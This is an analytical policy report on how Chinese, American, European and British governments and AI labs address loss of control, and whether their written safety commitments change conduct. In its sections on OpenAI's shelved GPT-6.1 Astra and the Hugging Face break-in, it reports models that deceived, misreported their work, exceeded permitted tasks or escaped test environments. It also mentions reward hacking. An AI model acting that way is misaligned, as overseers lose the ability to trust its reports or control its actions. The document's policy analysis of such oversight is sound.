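Governments state their economic aims openly. Chinese planners want AI to modernise industry and create new sources of growth, and the White House wants American companies to win the AI race. It is reasonable to infer that governments left loss of control out of their main plans to protect these aims, but none of the plans says so. Sheehan and Singer conclude that China currently gives development more weight than risk, both in what officials say and in what they do.

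In commentaries for *Chinese Assessments of AI* on four Chinese texts by officials and researchers, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University and Arcesati both describe AI as central to China's plans for growth. But Creemers considers risk management a first priority too, particularly where AI might threaten the political system. On this view, Chinese officials do attend to risk, though they worry about undesirable content and national security before misaligned AI.

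A government's wish to catch up in AI doesn't reliably predict whether it discusses loss of control. The United States leads in frontier AI, yet America's AI Action Plan doesn't mention misalignment, while the EU is far behind and has the strictest law in force.

Economic aims better explain the content of individual plans. Matt Sheehan, quoted in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, notes that China's AI Plus policy puts relatively little emphasis on frontier AI and focuses on using roughly today's systems to advance the Party's goals. A plan for using existing tools in factories and hospitals has less need to cover superintelligence than one that forecasts its arrival.

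### Confidence that the state can cope

According to CNA, Chinese policymakers generally see AI as powerful but governable, and expect technical standards, regulation and state oversight to contain the risks. They have some reason for confidence, since in 2023 Chinese companies delayed releasing their chatbots for months while the internet regulator finished its rules for generative AI.

This power is much weaker over research inside laboratories than over products, and weakest over foreign models. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September 2026 that advanced American models could endanger China's critical information systems.

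Some Chinese scholars also think the state lacks powers it needs. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have explicit authority to suspend the development or use of AI that could threaten human survival. Concordia AI reports that he rejects developing AI first and regulating it later, but wants strict conditions on the suspension power to prevent its abuse.

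A related explanation is that Chinese writers avoid public alarm. Logogram notes that prominent people generally do not contradict Party guidelines, but have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a position. AI safety seems to be such a subject. Zhou published his proposal in an academic journal, and a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the internet regulator organises, has warned of risks to "even human survival".

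Company founders may be more cautious. After Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in 2020, the authorities stopped the stock market listing of Ant, an Alibaba affiliate, and then tightened control over other technology companies. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* describes years in which founders avoided grand predictions and talked about compliance and stability. Such caution could explain why they said little about superintelligence. It does not explain the 2049 report as well, because the report predicts superintelligence but apparently does not discuss how people might lose control of it. Fear of official disapproval might explain that combination if optimism were safer than warnings, but scholars have been free to issue warnings, which suggests that fear is not the whole reason.

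### Open and closed models

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep their leading models closed. Users can often remove an open-weight model's safeguards easily, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026).

A government that benefits from open models might therefore avoid discussing dangers that would justify stopping their release. China benefits in several ways, according to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*:

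- **Computing power:** DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing a model lets developers around the world help to improve it.
- **Chips:** Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a published model, which reduces dependence on the American company Nvidia.
- **Independence:** Ministries, banks and the armed forces can run an open model on their own computers, so no foreign supplier can cut them off.
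- **Influence:** Developing countries that adopt Chinese models may also adopt Chinese technical standards.

Cheung and Wang offer these explanations for government policy, but companies give more commercial reasons. Li Zixuan, an executive at Z.ai, said his company learned from DeepSeek's success that an open model could bring both fame and business. He also said that Americans would not trust a Chinese company's model if they could use it only through the company's own service.

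Chinese officials may also believe they will have time to react. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) reports that several Chinese experts expect American companies to encounter misalignment or loss of control first, because their models are more advanced. Chinese regulators could then learn from the American response and block a dangerous release. This would make it reasonable to treat loss of control as a problem for later.

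The gap between leaders and followers may be small, however. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyberattack abilities. The advantage of being second also depends on the leaders disclosing what goes wrong, and the European Commission has complained that it learned of some incidents from the press.

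Two facts count against industry structure as an explanation for what the documents leave out. First, America's AI Action Plan also strongly supports open models, as The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) points out. If support for open models led governments to omit these topics, it would do so in both countries. Second, Chinese regulators do discuss the dangers of open models, and have since the 2025 version of their framework.

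Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control over AI at a May 2026 meeting convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Developers would file basic models with regulators, frontier models would face security assessments and export controls, and companies would normally keep the most sensitive technology closed. The commerce ministry has discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. When China introduced new AI export controls that autumn, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described them as "not the end of open weight".

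Chinese leaders may accept open models mainly because the models are not yet dangerous enough to restrict. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argues that publishing a model below the frontier carries few risks and brings large geopolitical benefits, and that China may stop publishing its models once they become more dangerous.

Industry structure has a clearer effect on the safeguards people propose. Amodei's plan to place evaluators inside laboratories suits an industry where a few companies keep control of their models. An evaluator inside Moonshot could test a model before it was published, but could not monitor what thousands of other organisations did with it afterwards.

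### The slowdown appeals of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. Two days later the state newspaper China Daily called the appeals a "coordinated play". Its editorial, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, accuses the companies of trying to hold back Chinese AI, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

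Chinese readers could reasonably conclude that Amodei wanted the United States to slow down only while it stayed ahead. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) adds that he wanted action against smuggling and against remote access to data centres outside China. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, he also argued that a Chinese lead in AI could "pose grave danger" to the world.

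His safety concerns may still have been sincere, since someone who fears careless AI development may want both a slower pace and a lead for the developers they trust most. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) argues that the companies' real motive is market dominance, because they are still expanding their computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares. But a company afraid to slow down alone would do the same while it waited for an agreement.

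American politicians used the rivalry with China to argue against a slowdown. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable but thought it important to stay ahead of China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports these remarks and quotes Chinese experts who believe that both American camps want to contain China. Amodei himself said his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down.

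Chinese officials described the danger despite the rivalry. On the day of the China Daily editorial, TC260 published the third version of its framework, which warns about AI that improves itself, the same danger Amodei had used to argue for slowing down. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China suggests a reason in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*: she thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Rivalry therefore seems to affect which remedies governments reject more than which dangers they recognise.

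Fear of losing an AI race may also have a stronger effect on American plans than on Chinese ones. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that racing towards AGI would encourage both countries to neglect safety, but that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, this fear cannot explain much of the silence in China's national plans. It fits America's AI Action Plan better, because the White House presents AI in that plan as a race to win.

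### Who advises governments

In China, concern about AI safety grew first among leading scientists and then gained some support in top policy circles, as Sheehan described in 2024. One would expect that order if advisers influenced officials, but Geopolitechs judged a year later that much of the academic debate seemed to have little effect on policy.

Experts can give AI risk much more attention than political leaders do, as the World Internet Conference of November 2025 shows. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report there, with about 40 contributors, that proposed international emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and stopping the use of a model. Yet the official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. Concordia AI concludes that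 experts, not top leaders, were driving the discussion of frontier risks. Xi's speech on loss of control came eight months later, but the timing alone does not show that the experts persuaded him.

Advisers had a more visible role in Brussels, where Yoshua Bengio helped lead the drafting of the Code of Practice. Safety researchers also work for the British government's testing institute, but Britain raised concerns about non-aligned AGI in its national strategy two years before the institute existed. Governments that worry about misalignment are more likely to hire people who study it, so official concern may lead to the hiring of safety researchers as well as result from it.

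The US government also receives many expert warnings about AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that American technical and scientific organisations mostly presented AI as a possible threat to all humanity, while government bodies framed it more narrowly, in line with their own responsibilities. Having safety researchers nearby does not ensure that government documents will emphasise the same risks if officials have other priorities.

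### A West that fears and a China that builds?

Many Chinese documents discuss loss of control and many Western ones do not, which counts against the cultural explanation for the difference in emphasis.

| | Little or nothing about loss of control | Measures against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| **Western documents** | America's AI Action Plan; the EU's AI Continent Action Plan; Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan | The EU's AI Act; the American agencies' practices for control incidents |
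| **Chinese documents** | The 2049 report; AI Plus; the 15th Five-Year Plan | The AI Safety Governance Framework; the Fudan reports; Xi's speech of July 2026 |

Culture also changes too slowly to explain the shift in Washington. The Action Plan, which does not mention misalignment, came less than two years after Biden's executive order, under a different president.

*AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* applies a more careful version of the argument to the technology industry. It describes a "faith gap" in China, where people constantly talk about AGI without believing in it. The essay argues that Silicon Valley tends to see technology as a force with its own direction, while Chinese technologists see it as a tool. Someone who sees AI as a tool has less reason to imagine it resisting its owner. But the essay also describes the government crackdown that made founders cautious, and presents Wu's speech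 as a sign that the culture is changing.

Public opinion may also matter. In *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026), the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that Chinese people adopt AI faster than Americans because they fear it less. Lower fear could make it easier for officials to promote AI, but Triolo was explaining consumer behaviour rather than government documents.

Foreign expectations can also create a false puzzle. Webster warns that asking why China has not restricted open models assumes there was good reason to expect it to. The same caution applies to the 2049 report, which did not have to address the questions that worry American researchers. But there was also a domestic reason to expect the report to discuss loss of control, because China's regulator had named it as a danger more than a year before the report came out.

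### Different priorities or diplomatic language?

Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, believes that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". CAICT's report supports his view, as it accepted that losing control of AGI would be extremely serious but ranked other problems higher. It also found that Chinese and foreign safety tests use similar methods for different purposes. Foreign tests tend to look for severe risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests mainly check whether models follow domestic laws, policies and values.

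Tse was speaking about experts, who may agree more than their governments do. Differences in priority can also have large practical effects. If one country tests for deception and another for political compliance, a deceptive model could pass the second country's tests even if experts in both countries agree that deception is dangerous.

Sceptics suspect that Chinese officials and scientists talk about AI safety mainly to make a good impression abroad. The AI Safety Governance Framework provides some support for this. In its second version, TC260 wrote that it had created the first to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus among governments.

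But the framework could serve both a diplomatic and a domestic purpose, and Sheehan and Singer found that it had mainly influenced Chinese standards. Scientists' statements are also hard to explain as a performance for foreigners, because Logogram found that most of the remarks it studied were in Chinese and that many came from speeches given only to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad.

Logogram accepts a milder form of the sceptics' argument. Some Chinese experts may discuss AI safety partly to join an international group of farsighted scientists, especially if their interest is recent and their comments are vague. This explanation does not fit Huang well, because his interest goes back at least to 2015. But the academy he chairs has not produced much safety research, even though he has called for as much investment in dealing with the risks as in development.

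## Do the written commitments change what governments and laboratories do?

Written commitments sometimes lead to new tests, questions and delays, but companies and governments also act without them. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model because of faults for which its published framework sets no limit. A month earlier the Chinese company Z.ai delayed a model, although it had published no safety framework by the end of 2025. Twenty months passed between China's first official warning about loss of control and a policy on AI agents that reflected it. Many of the changes in 2026 followed an accident, the July break-in at Hugging Face, rather than a new document.

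### China: from a warning to a draft standard

TC260, the Chinese standards committee, wrote in September 2024 that AI might one day copy itself and compete with people for control. China's first national standards on AI security, completed the following year, concentrated on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. The drafts dated from 2024, so their contents may predate the warning. But TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies, issued in September 2025, did not explicitly cover frontier risks either.

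Officials did more in 2026. A specialist told ChinaTalk in May that officials had recently created a working group on technical standards for AI safety. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory leads the group. The policy on AI agents also came out in May, and a mandatory standard for agent safety is now being drafted.

China may also be closer to passing a general AI law. In 2025 its legislative plans suggested no hurry to do so. But in August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

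Testing has changed less. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, which is much weaker than requiring them to pass one. The standards also provide for outside experts to audit open models. Until the agent standard takes effect, a Chinese developer would probably break no rule by never checking whether its model deceives testers.

### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would wait two weeks before publishing the parameters of its new model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted time to test and strengthen its safeguards.

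Z.ai wrote in *GLM-5.3*, the model description it published on Hugging Face, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The company kept the base model from GLM-5.2 and changed only the later stages of training, yet scores on tests of exploiting security flaws more than doubled. Rules based on total computing power, like the thresholds in EU and American texts, could miss a jump of this kind.

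During Z.ai's two-week delay, selected security partners evaluated the model, which gave defenders a short head start. Z.ai then released it under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this open release with the lasting limits at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

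Z.ai acted more cautiously in August than its published record suggests. It may have been following an internal procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that Z.ai had begun to share more about how it assesses risks.

In October 2026 Concordia AI reported on safety work at other Chinese developers: a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on cyberattacks by Moonshot's Kimi, and DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training by cheating. A search limited to published frameworks would miss this work, though outsiders cannot easily judge how thorough it is.

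### European Union: signatures, refusals and questions

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's Code of Practice. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Elon Musk's X signed only the safety chapter and that Meta did not sign.

Whether a company has signed the Code is a poor guide to the quality of its own policy. In its 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute called Meta's framework relatively comprehensive but said that Meta would act too late and had not made clear who decides. Musk's AI company, xAI, had numerical thresholds but did not specify what it would do if a model crossed one. Meta must obey the AI Act whether or not it signs the Code, so comparing it with the signatories would show the effect of the Code alone, not of the law.

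The law has at least changed what companies write. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the AI Act and uses the legal thresholds for computing power. OpenAI keeps it separate from the Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently.

The European AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026, the month its powers took effect. Some covered safety and security. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office, according to Mondaq. A company that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine, and if the answers are inadequate, the office can test the model itself.

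As far as public reports show, the Commission has not yet fined a frontier developer or withdrawn a model over safety. Four months is a short time for an investigation. The Commission also faces political pressure in both directions. Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Researchers and campaign groups, meanwhile, urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind that appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

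The AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The Commission has since opened a whistleblower tool, which could reveal incidents that developers would prefer to keep quiet.

A whistleblower may still report something the law does not cover. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, the lawyer Huijts concludes that the AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before release. The Commission may therefore have little to rely on during development except the promises of the Code's signatories.

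A California law requires large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around safety controls. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the state can seek a fine from a large developer that makes materially false statements about its compliance.

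### United States: more than 40 tests and few public results

Under America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government was to test frontier models for national security risks. In May 2026 CAISI, the federal testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. It had also renegotiated its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the plan.

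The practice was older than the plan, however. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that the centre's core work stayed much the same after its name and rhetoric changed, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. The plan seems to have helped extend existing tests to more companies. The agreements match the plan's section on misuse much more closely than its few lines on controlling AI.

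By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened or missing safeguards, which lets testers see what a model can do when it does not refuse. CAISI said the agreements support voluntary improvements to products, but it gave no example of a model that a developer had changed or delayed because of a test. Without such examples, the number of evaluations is not evidence that testing changed what developers did.

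The centre's position is also insecure. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as its director after four days, reportedly because White House officials were concerned about his links to Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing to lower its safeguards on autonomous weapons by designating the company a supply chain risk. Another part of the government was testing Anthropic's models for dangers at the time.

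The White House finalised a separate voluntary scheme for testing AI models' hacking abilities in August 2026. Trump had ordered it in June, before the Hugging Face break-in, so it is one of the clearer cases of an American text leading to a new procedure. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the scheme's completion to a few weeks after the break-in, which may have added urgency.

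### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The tests found two main problems. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some cases it used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had also improved, becoming less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described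 the difficulty as a trade-off, since an agent that persists despite obstacles is more useful but may also exceed its limits.

The requirements behind this decision seem to have come from procedures newer than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. The Preparedness Framework did not clearly require the decision. Its April 2025 version requires safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches certain levels of ability, but it sets no limit on how often a model may mislead its user or exceed its permissions.

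OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published seven weeks after the decision, describes the wider system. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Developers must prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for its next use. Frontier training takes place without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox to check that it holds.

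OpenAI attributes much of this to the Hugging Face break-in. After the break-in, it paused some frontier training for two weeks. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August under stricter requirements. The company therefore changed its conduct before it described most of the new rules.

OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra was costly, which makes it better evidence of a working safeguard than a test that every model passes. But customers might have rejected an agent that misreports its work, so OpenAI could have had commercial as well as safety reasons to wait.

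### Anthropic says it has met its threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the speed of AI progress. On 10 November 2026 the company declared in its amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Five days earlier, the evaluation group METR had published its own estimate. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that progress there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence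 was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was contributing.

Meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to keep more records and publish an independently reviewed Risk Report, but not to slow down. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Declaring that the threshold has been met would once have raised the question of whether to stop, but now it mainly leads to more monitoring and disclosure.

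Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met before it had to. It could have waited for proof, which outsiders would have struggled to supply. But by admitting the danger, Anthropic also told potential investors that it expected its research to accelerate.

Outside scrutiny of these promises still depends on the company. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but Mother Jones points out that this falls far short of the independence expected of bank examiners. Anthropic decides who gets access and what they may publish. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that companies' policies commonly include plans for external oversight, but the companies still arrange that oversight themselves.

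### Are the models becoming less risky?

If written commitments work well, the effect should eventually appear in safety test results. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is one outside attempt to measure this. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the first version, launched in 2025, which tracked models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI wanted to apply the same tests to every company and repeat them over time, because developers' own reports are hard to compare and most outside evaluations happen only once.

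In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. The documents are also usually more specific about misuse than about loss of control. This does not show that the documents caused the difference, because training a model to refuse requests for weapon recipes may be easier than training it to be honest during a test.

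Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its platform on 19 July 2026. The August update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The direction is worrying, particularly after two years in which governments and companies published so many commitments. The size of the increase is harder to interpret, because an index can rise when models become more capable, when their safeguards get worse or when testers change their methods, and this increase appeared just after the launch.

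### Money and staff

Governments publish too little about their spending on AI safety for a fair comparison. The available figures measure different things.

| Government | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 38 staff | The new team enforcing the rules on general-purpose models |
| Britain | £15 million | Research grants under the Alignment Project |
| United States | $100 million a year for three years | Funding for CAISI in a draft bill, not yet law |
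| China | No comparable public figure | Work is spread across regulators, standards bodies, universities and laboratories |

The EU also has a panel of 60 independent experts, which has held its first meeting, and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes the panel as support for the AI Office, so its members should not be counted as enforcement staff. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point. This delay mainly affects the rules on particular uses of AI, because the AI Office supervises frontier models itself.

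The figures don't allow a ranking of the four governments. Britain's is a research fund, the American one is a proposal, and the European one leaves out salaries, computing power and contracts. The EU's €1 billion for its Apply AI Strategy is easier to find than any total for supervising frontier models, but this may reflect how budgets are published more than it reflects priorities. Companies' spending is equally hard to compare, but it may be much larger. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, and at a company that spends billions on computing, that could easily exceed Britain's grants.

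### Did the documents cause the changes?

The order of events often suggests that governments and laboratories respond to incidents rather than to earlier written commitments. After the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, OpenAI changed its training, TC260 added escapes from test environments to its framework, and American agencies published practices for agents that act without instructions. Earlier documents may still have helped by giving officials and engineers a name for the problem and a list of possible responses.

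Companies that make promises may already be more careful, which makes it hard to tell whether the promises change what they do. Anthropic would probably test its models for sabotage even without a published policy, because its founders were worried about the subject. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and none is a close match for Anthropic without a policy. The public evidence is also skewed, because delayed launches make the news, while outsiders rarely hear about models that companies released despite doubts or quietly abandoned.

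California's quarterly summaries could provide better evidence. Large developers have had to assess the risks of their internal models since January 2026, six months before the break-in. If the state published even redacted summaries, researchers could check whether companies had identified before July the danger of an agent escaping from a test, and what they had done about it.
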